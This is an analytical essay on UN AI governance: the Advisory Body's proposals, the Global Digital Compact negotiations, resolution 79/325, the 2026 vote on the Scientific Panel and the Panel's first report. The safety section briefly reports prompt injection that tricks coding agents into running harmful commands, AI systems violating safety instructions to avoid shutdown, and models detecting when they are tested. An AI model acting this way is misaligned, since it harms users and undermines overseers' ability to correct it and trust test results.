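The case for the scientific panel starts from the fact that companies with expensive laboratories know far more than most governments about what their models can do. This is unfair to countries without laboratories, and dangerous because a government cannot prepare for a risk it has not heard of. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted a panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts who would summarise research rather than conduct it. The policy dialogue would give the absent countries a place to discuss the findings. The Advisory Body suggested that one of the dialogue's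 two yearly meetings could focus on opportunities and the other on risks.

Standards mostly concern safety. The main international standards bodies had adopted three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by June 2024, yet even "safety" and "fairness" had no agreed definition. A developer could therefore call a model safe under one standard when it might fail another. Standards also affect equity, since small businesses in developing countries complained that inconsistent standards made it more expensive to operate abroad.

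The network and the fund are meant to address the AI divide. The experts wanted to "put a floor under" it, giving every country some minimum capacity rather than making countries equal. They thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries struggle to obtain, so the fund would pay for enough shared computing to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. To make safety part of the assistance, the fund would also pay for testing tools, and the network's centres would teach risk assessment alongside model-building, so developers who came for computing time would also learn to test their models.

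The data framework is meant to help countries and languages that are missing from the data on which companies train AI. In health care, around half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, one in Europe, one in Asia and the rest in North America. The experts proposed, among other things, data trusts, in which trustees control access to people's data on terms those people set. The AI office, the "glue" for these proposals, would be small, report to the Secretary-General and borrow staff from other UN agencies.

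### The expert surveys

In May 2024 the secretariat asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries to rate, on a scale from one to five, their concern that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Overall, 71 percent were concerned or very concerned. The sample was not random, because the secretariat invited people from its own and the members' networks and then added others whom respondents recommended. Half of the respondents were nationals of Western countries, including 72 Americans.

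The secretariat also asked about 14 harms. Damage to the integrity of information, such as through disinformation, ranked first, with 78 percent of respondents concerned or very concerned. States' use of AI in war followed at 75 percent, inequality from concentrated control over AI at 74 percent, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others at 72 percent. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about either of the two unintended harms on the list: autonomous actions by AI systems that nobody intended, including loss of human control, and harmful interactions between AI systems.

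Respondents from outside the West were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than Western respondents, with average scores of 3.28 and 2.95, one of the widest gaps in the survey. This does not fit the idea that loss of control worries mainly rich countries, though both groups ranked the risk near the bottom of their lists. The respondents were individual experts, many of them academics, so their answers are weak evidence of what their governments would accept. But the answers do suggest that a developing country's officials could find local experts who take such risks seriously.

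A second survey, in August 2024, covered only benefits and drew about 120 respondents from 38 countries. Of these, 46 percent thought that AI would probably bring major progress on the UN's development goals in richer countries within three years, while 21 percent thought so for poorer countries. When the secretariat asked what holds poorer countries back, respondents ranked weak infrastructure and lack of computing power highest among 13 barriers, and the lack of international governance and standards last. This ranking supports the fund more than the dialogue or the standards exchange.

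### Severe risks and an international agency

Guterres had invited the experts to consider a new international agency for AI, but they decided not to recommend one. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that it became clear during its consultations that nobody had made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The experts also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

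They also doubted that older agencies were a good model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deals with specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to make a nuclear weapon. AI has many more uses, companies develop much of it, and an AI-based weapon may be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

The advisory body named three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". It warned that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, their response might come too late. But it proposed only that experts, probably those on the scientific panel, monitor for such developments. It offered no test for deciding that a threshold had been crossed, and left any further step to governments. The incidents behind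 the Finnish president's appeal of September 2026 were at least a partial warning of the first development, but nothing in the advisory body's plan would have required governments to respond.

The experts' caution about binding limits applied mainly to civilian AI. On weapons, they wanted a clear prohibition on relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously, and urged states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

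The report links equity and restraint most clearly in its discussion of an AI agency. The experts described the "grand bargain" behind the IAEA, in which states share the benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees against its use in weapons. They suggested that if the world ever needed to enforce red lines for AI, the agreement might include pooled research and shared benefits "as part of the bargain". A developing country could then accept limits and inspections in return for access to technology. The experts did not say how much access states would receive or which limits they would accept.

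### Objections to the plan

One objection to the plan is that it does too little about frontier AI. The experts replied that they had focused on near-term risks and opportunities, "based on science". Their survey partly supports this focus, since respondents worried more about disinformation and war than about loss of control. But it asked only about the next 18 months, so it is not evidence that slower-moving risks deserve less attention. The experts themselves wrote that no one understands AI well enough "to fully control its outputs". In December 2023 they had also argued that uncertainty about risks should not paralyse governance. In the plan's favour, they wanted the policy dialogue to discuss risk thresholds and safety frameworks early on.

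The plan also risked duplicating existing work. A group of scientists was already writing an international report on the safety of advanced AI at the British government's request, the OECD tracked national AI policies, and the UN ran several yearly meetings on AI and the internet. Under their terms of reference, the experts had to avoid such overlap. They answered that none of the existing meetings reliably included every country and that their proposals would mostly connect what already existed. The standards exchange, for example, would collect standards without writing new ones. This is a good answer for the panel and the exchange, which could save governments work, but it is less convincing for the dialogue, because every additional meeting burdens countries with few diplomats.

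Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. A government could ignore the panel, conceal an AI incident from the dialogue and contribute nothing to the fund without breaking any rule. The UN AI Advisory Body pointed out the need for treaties, but also that rules can work without a powerful agency. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up to combat money laundering, has no founding treaty, but countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. In aviation, states can deny market access to those that fail international safety standards. But both examples depend on a penalty for non-compliance, and the Advisory Body proposed no equivalent for AI.

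The plan's dependence on voluntary money may be its greatest weakness. The experts estimated that the fund would need between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions such as computing time. They noted that this was less than 1 percent of private investment in AI in 2023, and argued that rich countries would also benefit from a broader digital economy. But their own review of existing funds suggests that such money is hard to raise. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports the development goals, raised $57.7 million in 2023, about a sixth of the lower estimate. Private donors had given it $83,155 since 2017, and nothing in 2023 or the first part of 2024. Companies were willing to spend more on their own programmes. Within days of the report's publication, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced at a UN event that the company would put $120 million into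 AI education and training through its own fund.

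## The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology with a chapter on AI. It is the first annex to the Pact for the Future, a declaration that world leaders approved at the Summit of the Future in New York. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) lists the Pact and its annexes together as resolution 79/1, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. The Compact has five objectives. The first four concern digital divides, the digital economy, a safe online space that respects human rights, and data. The fifth is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity".

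The Compact is only a recommendation to governments. Two weeks later, the American representative told the Assembly that the Pact and its annexes did not change any state's legal rights or duties, according to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024). The Compact has more force inside the UN, because the Assembly can assign work to UN officials. When governments "request" a report from the Secretary-General, they can expect to get one, so the requests were the parts of the AI chapter most likely to be carried out.

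### The AI paragraphs

The AI chapter runs from paragraph 50 to paragraph 63. In the first six paragraphs, governments set out principles and aims. They wanted a "risk-based approach" with full and equal representation of all countries, "especially developing countries", and recognised that the UN has "an important role" in governing AI. They promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems, and to promote "robust human oversight". The other eight paragraphs contain the actions, with verbs that vary considerably in strength.

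In paragraph 56 of the Compact, governments commit to establish a scientific panel on AI within the UN, with balanced geographical representation, to assess the technology's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Compact itself did not create the panel. Under paragraph 57, two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, would lead negotiations on how the panel should work, and the General Assembly would then have to adopt the result. It did so in resolution 79/325.

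Governments also commit in paragraph 56 to "initiate" a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and held alongside existing UN meetings. This is a weaker promise, since a single meeting would have satisfied it. Governments did not say how often the dialogue would meet or what it should produce.

The Compact's next paragraphs cover standards and capacity-building. Governments "call on" standards organisations, over which the Assembly has no authority, to work together on AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. They promise to promote AI that protects linguistic and cultural diversity. They also "encourage" international partnerships to provide training and to widen access to open models, open training data and compute. No specific party has to form these partnerships, so no government breaks a commitment if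 none are formed. In two further paragraphs, governments promise to use existing UN mechanisms to "bridge AI divides" and to promote cooperation on data sets and affordable computing power for developing countries.

Paragraph 63 deals with funding. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reproduces the text, in which governments "emphasize the importance of increased investment, particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". They request the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and to submit them "for consideration" by the Assembly. The Secretary-General had to report on the options, but the Assembly did not have to adopt any. Governments used firmer language for the panel of experts, which is cheap, than for financing.

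### Three versions of the AI chapter

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). They collected comments from delegations and rewrote the text themselves after each round. The zero draft (a UN term for the first full text) is dated 1 April, and the second revision is dated 26 June.

| Subject | Zero draft, April | Second revision, June | Adopted text, September |
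|---|---|---|---|
| UN's role in AI governance | "Central" | "Critical" | "Important" |
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months, early warning, common methods of assessment | Annual reports | No reporting schedule |
| Dialogue | Annual, among experts, including government AI safety institutes | Annual, among member states, with input from others | No set frequency; governments and all relevant stakeholders |
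| Safety rules | Shared safety frameworks and standards for non-military AI | Support for interoperable "safety standards as well as risk management" | Sharing of best practices and "common understanding" |
| Human oversight of AI | Not mentioned | "Robust" | "Robust" |
| Financing | Global fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | Global fund, no sum | Voluntary financing options |

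The safety provisions lost the most detail between April and September. In the April version, the panel would have warned governments of dangers and helped them agree on how to assess AI systems, and the dialogue would have built on the work of national safety institutes. By September, governments had kept the panel's task of assessing risk and added a general commitment to human oversight, but they had removed nearly all the specific safety measures. The Compact also has no equivalent of the American resolution's call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

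The drafts do not show which delegation asked for each deletion, but there is little reason to think that developing states wanted them all. The South Centre (2024) published a commentary on the zero draft that called the proposal for a panel to act as an early warning system "timely". The United States is more likely to have requested at least some of the cuts. In *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, Lynch (2024) reported on a confidential American paper that went to other governments that April. The American paper described as premature "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms". The United States doubted that a panel could reach consensus on technical questions and denied that the UN should be at the centre of multilateral work on AI. It did not get its way on the panel or the dialogue, but the changes to the UN's role, the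 panel's reports and the fund all brought the text closer to its position.

The human rights provisions also became weaker. In April the draft included a request for a proposal to set up a UN advisory service on human rights and digital technology. By June governments only took note of the UN human rights office's efforts to provide such advice "within existing resources". A commitment to "adhere to" UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics became a promise to take it into account. After the adoption, the British representative said the United Kingdom would have liked stronger language on human rights, while the Venezuelan representative complained that the summit's documents promoted human rights at the expense of development.

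On 11 July the co-facilitators put a third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). When an unofficial copy of the fourth revision appeared on 28 August, the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet policy, found that the passages on internet governance and on older UN digital processes had changed. Most of the AI chapter was already close to its final form in July, with the paragraph on financing the main exception.

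### What developing states gained and lost

In February 2024, before there was a draft, the Group of 77 gave the co-facilitators a list of requests that included technology transfer "on favorable terms", an end to "technological monopoly", a leading role for the UN in AI governance, and equal participation for all countries. The Group also proposed an international technology framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies. The Compact addressed participation in general terms but did not include the framework.

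On technology transfer, the Compact uses the same formula as the two resolutions of 2024, "on mutually agreed terms". The zero draft had described the transfer as "voluntary". That word was gone from the passage by June, a small gain for developing states, but the British representative said in October that the United Kingdom supports transfer on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms". The American and Israeli representatives made similar statements about the Pact. Egypt regretted that the Pact contained no ambitious language on flexibility in intellectual property rules, which could have helped developing countries build digital industries. Switzerland, which wanted the Pact to recognise the importance of protecting intellectual property, was also disappointed, because negotiators had removed the whole action on the subject.

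The proposed fund shrank before negotiations on the draft began. Lynch reports that the Advisory Body suggested $10 billion in start-up money at a briefing on 25 March. A week later the zero draft set a target of $100 million. The sum disappeared in June and the fund in July, when governments proposed only to "invite" the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". Developing states then won slightly stronger wording. In the adopted text the invitation is a request, and the Secretary-General must take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund. Donors gained the word "voluntary", which rules out compulsory contributions.

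The text was compatible with both sides' interpretations. On 7 October the European Union's representative welcomed the request for options but said that a global fund was "only one potential option". The same day, Cuba's representative asked the Secretary-General to put forward "concrete proposals to set up a global fund" without delay. The financing remained unsettled, and the disagreement carried over to the next negotiation.

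Developing states did not get the Compact to mention sanctions. In 2023 a Group of 77 statement asked for it to recognise the harmful effects of "unilateral coercive measures", and the Group raised the subject again in February 2024. Syria's representative regretted in October that the Pact mentions such measures but the Compact does not. The omission matters for AI because some governments regard export controls on chips as such measures. The Compact's closest language is a commitment to an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment", which entered the text by June. It resembles the phrase about the business environment in the American and Chinese resolutions, but governments tied it to helping small businesses compete, so it is a poor basis for an argument about chip export controls. Sixteen countries that call themselves like-minded, including China, Cuba, Egypt,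 Pakistan and Russia, complained that negotiators had left similar language on science and technology out of the Pact.

One principle in the Compact fits the equity framing better than anything in the zero draft. Governments agreed that they cannot properly include everyone in the digital economy without tackling "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". They did not say how to do this or name any company, but developing states can cite the sentence in later negotiations as language that the United States and the European Union accepted.

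### The attempt to amend the Pact

On the morning of the summit, nobody was sure the Pact would pass. Guterres had three speeches ready, one for adoption, one for rejection and one in case the outcome was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's independent report on the day, *Summit of the Future Highlights* (2024), attributes the uncertainty to several failed silence procedures and a last-minute Russian amendment.

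Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, asked the Assembly to postpone its decision. If the Assembly went ahead, he wanted to add an amendment based on the principle of non-interference in states' domestic affairs, the Russian state news agency TASS reported. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, moved not to vote on the amendment, and Mexico supported the motion. It passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it, and China abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact.

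In the recorded vote, members of the Group of 77 cast five of the seven votes against the motion, but these five were a small minority of the Group, and African states led the defence of the text. The vote is weak evidence of developing states' support for the AI chapter, because it concerned a package that also included reform of the Security Council and of international finance.

Russia objected mostly on grounds of sovereignty and procedure. An earlier resolution required governments to agree on the summit's documents in advance by consensus, and Russia's representative argued in October that they had not done so. He also rejected wording that, in his view, treated non-governmental organisations as the equals of states in decisions on technology. Iran's representative listed ten provisions of the Compact that Iran could not accept. None were in the AI chapter, but she insisted that any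 mechanism for governing AI must respect national sovereignty. Argentina, under President Javier Milei, disassociated itself from the Pact and both annexes.

China had told the negotiators in April that the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance". In October its ambassador, Fu Cong, welcomed the Compact and said that a "small circle" should not monopolise the governance of new technologies. The United States had called new panels premature six months earlier, but its representative was now "proud to have supported" the Compact. He warned against duplication and said that nothing in the Compact mandates a UN office on AI, an idea the United States opposed. The European Union also worried about duplication, and wanted the new panel and dialogue to include human rights and a role for non-governmental participants.

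Speaking for the Group of 77, Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, said she hoped that the Pact would not become "another futile exercise". In the speech, which the South Centre published as *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), she welcomed an agreement to start an "Annual" dialogue on AI, but governments had removed the word "Annual" in July. Her speechwriters had probably worked from the June draft, which suggests that even the Group's leadership found it hard to keep up with the changes.

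### What became of the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body's final report appeared too late for governments to go through it and decide on each proposal. But they had known most of the ideas since the March briefing, when the experts presented early versions of six of the seven proposals. The seventh, the data framework, came later.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | Outcome in the Compact |
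|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Accepted in principle; details left to a later resolution |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Accepted in principle, with no set frequency |
| AI standards exchange | Not created; a call on standards organisations to collaborate |
| Capacity development network | Not created; encouragement of partnerships and use of existing mechanisms |
| Global fund for AI | Not created; a request for voluntary financing options |
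| Global AI data framework | Not created; a UN working group to discuss data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Not created; a request to propose an office for digital technology as a whole |

The two proposals that governments accepted were the ones the Advisory Body had justified on both equity and safety grounds. These proposals also gave every country a place in the discussion without requiring any country to pay or change its rules. Governments did not accept any of the three recommendations based mainly on equity as the Advisory Body had designed them.

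Concern about overlap helps explain this caution, and it was not limited to Western countries. The United States had asked in an early submission that the Compact not duplicate existing UN work, and Switzerland wanted the panel and dialogue to build on existing forums. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), an assessment from the developing countries' side, also found "considerable confusion" about how the Compact relates to existing UN initiatives.

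### The review from 2027

In the adopted text, governments agreed to hold one high-level meeting to review the Compact, during the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The zero draft had provided for such a meeting every two years, each with a negotiated declaration on progress. The Group of 77 had been wary of new regular reviews, though it accepted that some follow-up might be useful if governments agreed on it.

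At the review, governments could adopt a new resolution with any changes they agree on, such as restoring the early warning function, setting a target for a fund, or giving the dialogue a text to negotiate. They could also narrow the panel's mandate or let the dialogue end. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that an early draft of the resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue scheduled their review for the same meeting. But the review cannot turn the Compact into a treaty or make any state contribute money. If governments again work by consensus, the states that resisted a fund and stronger safety provisions in 2024 will be able to do so again.

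## The scientific panel: its mandate, the American objection and its first report

In the Global Digital Compact, governments had promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI without deciding how either would work. The General Assembly decided this in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 experts summarise research for governments, and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Less than six months later, the United States forced a vote on the choice of experts and lost by 117 to 2. In July 2026 the Panel published its first report, which gives recent measurements of the AI divide and a bleak account of how well anyone can control the most capable AI systems.

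### The negotiation of resolution 79/325

Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, led the negotiations. The timeline in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that delegations went through the first full draft five times in April and May 2025. The method of choosing the experts was different in each of the first three versions. In the March draft, according to the website Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Secretary-General would have appointed a committee of 20 experts alongside a second body of 40. In May the facilitators proposed a single panel of 40 and a separate committee to appoint it. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, governments would have nominated ten of the committee's members and the Secretary-General would have picked the other ten. In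 June the facilitators dropped the committee and proposed that the Secretary-General draw up a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint.

| Subject | Second revision, June | Third revision, June | Fourth revision, July | Adopted text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure compulsory | Disclosure compulsory | Disclosure compulsory |
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
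| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| AI capacity as a subject for the Dialogue | Two words, "capacity gaps" | Capacity-building, access, computing and skills | As in June | As in June |
| Result of the Dialogue | A chapter in the Compact's review | A resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

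The second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third revision made disclosure compulsory and limited each country to two members. The fourth omitted that limit and any mention of nominations by governments. The facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), circulated it on 17 July and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one delegation evidently objected, because the text the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later contains both provisions again.

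Iran wanted governments to have still more control over the choice of experts, which it said "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. Governments that nominate experts may favour loyal ones, which endangers the Panel's independence. But nominations can also bring in good scientists from countries that UN officials know little about, so a developing state could want them either to place loyal experts on the Panel or to get its good scientists considered.

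The plans for using the results became less ambitious. In June the facilitators wanted governments to adopt a resolution on AI governance before the Compact's review, and in July they wanted a negotiated declaration. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments could still agree on language about limits in those consultations, but the text does not require a declaration or a resolution.

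Developing states did better on capacity-building. From the third revision on, the text covers support for capacity-building "to bridge artificial intelligence divides", access to AI applications, and high-performance computing and the skills to use it. The Assembly also encouraged UN agencies to draw on the Panel and the Dialogue when they help developing countries, though only within the agencies' existing resources. Iraq's representative, speaking for the Group of 77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on capacity-building or participation, according to the UN's summary of the August meeting. A writer in Tech Policy Press criticized governments for acknowledging the capacity gaps but deferring the solutions to later discussions.

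### Terms for the Panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets three-year terms for the Panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity. They assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by synthesising existing research, and do not test models themselves. They must give governments one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs when they consider it necessary. Because the Panel can publish these briefs at any time, it can use them as warnings, which partly makes up for the early warning function that governments removed from the Compact in 2024.

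The Secretary-General has to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people, with attention to regional and gender balance and to candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees cannot serve. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

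The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and includes companies and civil society groups as well as governments. The Assembly gave it the aim of helping AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides. Safe AI is the first of seven subjects listed under that aim, and capacity gaps are the second. The Assembly thus formally placed safety within a development agenda, which would have suited the Group of 77. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel may deal with military AI. The Assembly can decide at the Compact's review whether to continue the terms of both bodies.

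### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The 40 have 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Seventeen are nationals of Group of 77 countries, not counting the two from China, and eight of the 17 are African. The balance rules do not cover where members work, so an African researcher at an American university counts towards Africa's share. The members later elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about losing control of AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

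At the meeting on 12 February, the Assembly first appointed two members of a UN inspection unit, one of them American, without a vote. The American representative then asked for a recorded vote on appointing the Panel. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

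The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer also reported that the United States was concerned about a "nontransparent" selection and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

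The argument about the mandate is weak. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the UN Charter, and the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI two years earlier. It had also let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote, although it asked for one on a different resolution that same morning. The Panel also cannot regulate anything, since it may not even recommend a policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The Assembly required the selection criteria to be published, but not the reasons for choosing one candidate over another.

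Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77, recalled the Group's demand for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI, and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". She did not dispute the American reading of the UN's mandate. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, answered the point about sovereignty more directly, arguing that AI makes countries interdependent in ways no state can govern alone.

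Supporters of the Panel wanted different things from it. China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Iran wanted impartial scientific guidance for developing countries. The European Union and the United Kingdom both stressed independence, and the British representative asked members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it said the Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject just one expert. The UN's summary includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia, both members of the Group of 77.

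Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not vote, a large number given that the Group of 77 had wanted the Panel. The European Union's statement welcoming the Panel covered 42 states, including Ukraine. If all of them except Ukraine voted yes, no more than about 76 of the 117 yes votes came from the rest of the world, so roughly 50 of the Group's 130 or more members did not vote in favour. Most of them probably had nothing against the Panel. Small missions often miss votes, and some states may have lost their vote because of unpaid dues. But the result is better evidence that the American position was isolated than that developing states cared strongly about the Panel.

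### Measurements of the AI divide

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months of work. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. They treated the AI divide as a gap in three kinds of capacity: infrastructure, talent, and the ability to govern AI and use it in public services. They wrote that a country that relies on foreign models and data centres may be able to use AI but lose "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit".

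The Panel took its figures from other people's work, including academic studies, Stanford University's yearly AI Index and a report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency.

| Subject | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 75% in the United States, 15% in China, 10% elsewhere | Study of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, public and private |
| Models | 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, 13 from elsewhere | Stanford's AI Index |
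| Talent | Concentrated in a few firms and countries | General statement, with no count by country |
| Languages | Over 7,000 in use; AI serves a small fraction of them well | Academic studies and a map of data sets and models |
| Governance | 118 countries outside major AI governance discussions; fewer than a third of developing countries with a national AI strategy | UNCTAD's report of 2025 and an academic article |

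The compute figure comes from a better list than the one the Advisory Body used in 2024, which left out many company data centres. But the new list covers only known clusters, so it misses secret data centres. American export controls may give Chinese companies more reason for secrecy, in which case China's true share would be higher. The figure also shows where the machines are, but little about who owns or uses them. A Kenyan company that rents computing time in Virginia adds nothing to Kenya's share. A journalist at the launch used the figure to claim that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, which is a stronger claim than the study can support.

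The American share is also around three quarters by a second measurement in the report. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, the Panel estimated that the largest American cloud companies would make $770 billion of capital investments in 2026, about three times as much as the rest of the world combined. However, these companies build some of their data centres abroad and spend part of the money on things other than AI.

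China produced 33 percent of the 107 notable models of 2025, more than double its share of compute, and the United States produced 55 percent. Chinese developers may need less compute per model, the list of clusters may miss many of theirs, or the threshold for a "notable" model may be low enough to include models that need little compute. The choice of measure greatly affects the gap between China and the United States, but it hardly affects the share of all other countries, which have 12 percent of the models and 10 percent of the compute. Those figures overstate what developing countries have, because they include Europe, Japan and South Korea.

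The language figures come partly from a 2026 study co-written by Panel member Anna Korhonen. It estimates that more than 1,000 languages have the speakers, data and digital foundations that AI developers would need to include them properly. A map in the report shows how many data sets and models exist for each country's native languages on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, but it is a poor guide to their quality. The Panel's example of poor quality is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis.

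The Panel's evidence is weakest on governance. Its figure of 118 countries is almost certainly the Advisory Body's 2024 count of countries that had joined none of seven initiatives outside the UN. The Panel repeated it in the present tense in July 2026, although the same countries had been able to take part in UN negotiations on AI for nearly two years. The Panel also wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This is very plausible and matters more for safety than the compute figure does, but the Panel did not say how many governments can test a model.

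### What the Panel found on safety

The Panel described AI capabilities as growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or control them. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had doubled every four to seven months. On CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, the best score rose from about 23 to 83 percent in a year. AI has advanced especially fast in software, so neither figure shows how quickly agents are improving at other work, such as running a clinic.

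Safeguards had not kept up. The Panel reported that attackers could hide instructions in documents that widely used coding agents read, and so trick the agents into running harmful commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions so as to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Developers design most safety tests and choose what to share with governments, so the assurance that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill".

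The Panel called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it included only claims that satisfied 40 people from very different backgrounds.

### Whether the report joins equity and safety

Most of the report treats equity and safety separately. One chapter covers concentration and the AI divide, another covers agents and loss of control, and the seven subject areas in the second half hardly refer to one another. But the Panel connects the two concerns in at least three places.

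Language is the clearest example. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as a scam in an East African language that works through mobile payments. A developer who tests a model only in English could therefore release it as safe when it is not safe for Tigrinya speakers. In this case, better representation improves safety, and its only cost is money.

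The Panel listed national and regional AI safety institutes and training placements for regulators among ways to reduce the AI divide. A government that can test models needs to rely less on developers' promises and has more to contribute when states discuss common rules.

The third is open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The usual debate about them concerns independence from suppliers and the risk of misuse. The Panel added that a country can use these models to keep sensitive data at home, but that users can also remove the safeguards. It called the resulting safety gap "important to address" but did not say how open models should be as they become more dangerous.

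The Panel was similarly brief about its best example of a conflict between safety and equity. Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that had survived decades of human review, and the company limited access to selected organisations so that criminals could not use it. The restriction is a sensible safeguard, but it also means that a bank in a country without a partner organisation cannot use the model to find flaws in its own systems, although it faces the same attackers. The Panel said only that "equitable deployment" was a matter for international policy. It also expected national security concerns to restrict access to the strongest models, and in the same paragraph described wider access to compute as a way to reduce dependence. It did not discuss how much compute would become a risk, or export controls on chips, which raise the same question.

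Bengio made a stronger connection at the launch, according to the UN's automatic transcript. He argued that if AI capabilities level off soon, other countries will catch up and power will be less concentrated. If capabilities keep growing exponentially, the gap between the "haves and the have-nots" will probably widen, and AI could become a tool of domination. On this view, slower progress in frontier AI would reduce both the danger and the divide. This could give developing states a reason to support limits on frontier AI, but Bengio did not draw that conclusion, and the report does not contain the argument in this form. He said that the AI divide, sovereignty and the concentration of power had been central to states' questions when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June.

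*First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released*, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, praised the Panel for treating the global South as more than a recipient of technology. It also called for more attention to subjects including public computing power, export controls and ways to verify what AI agents have done.

### The brief on AI agents

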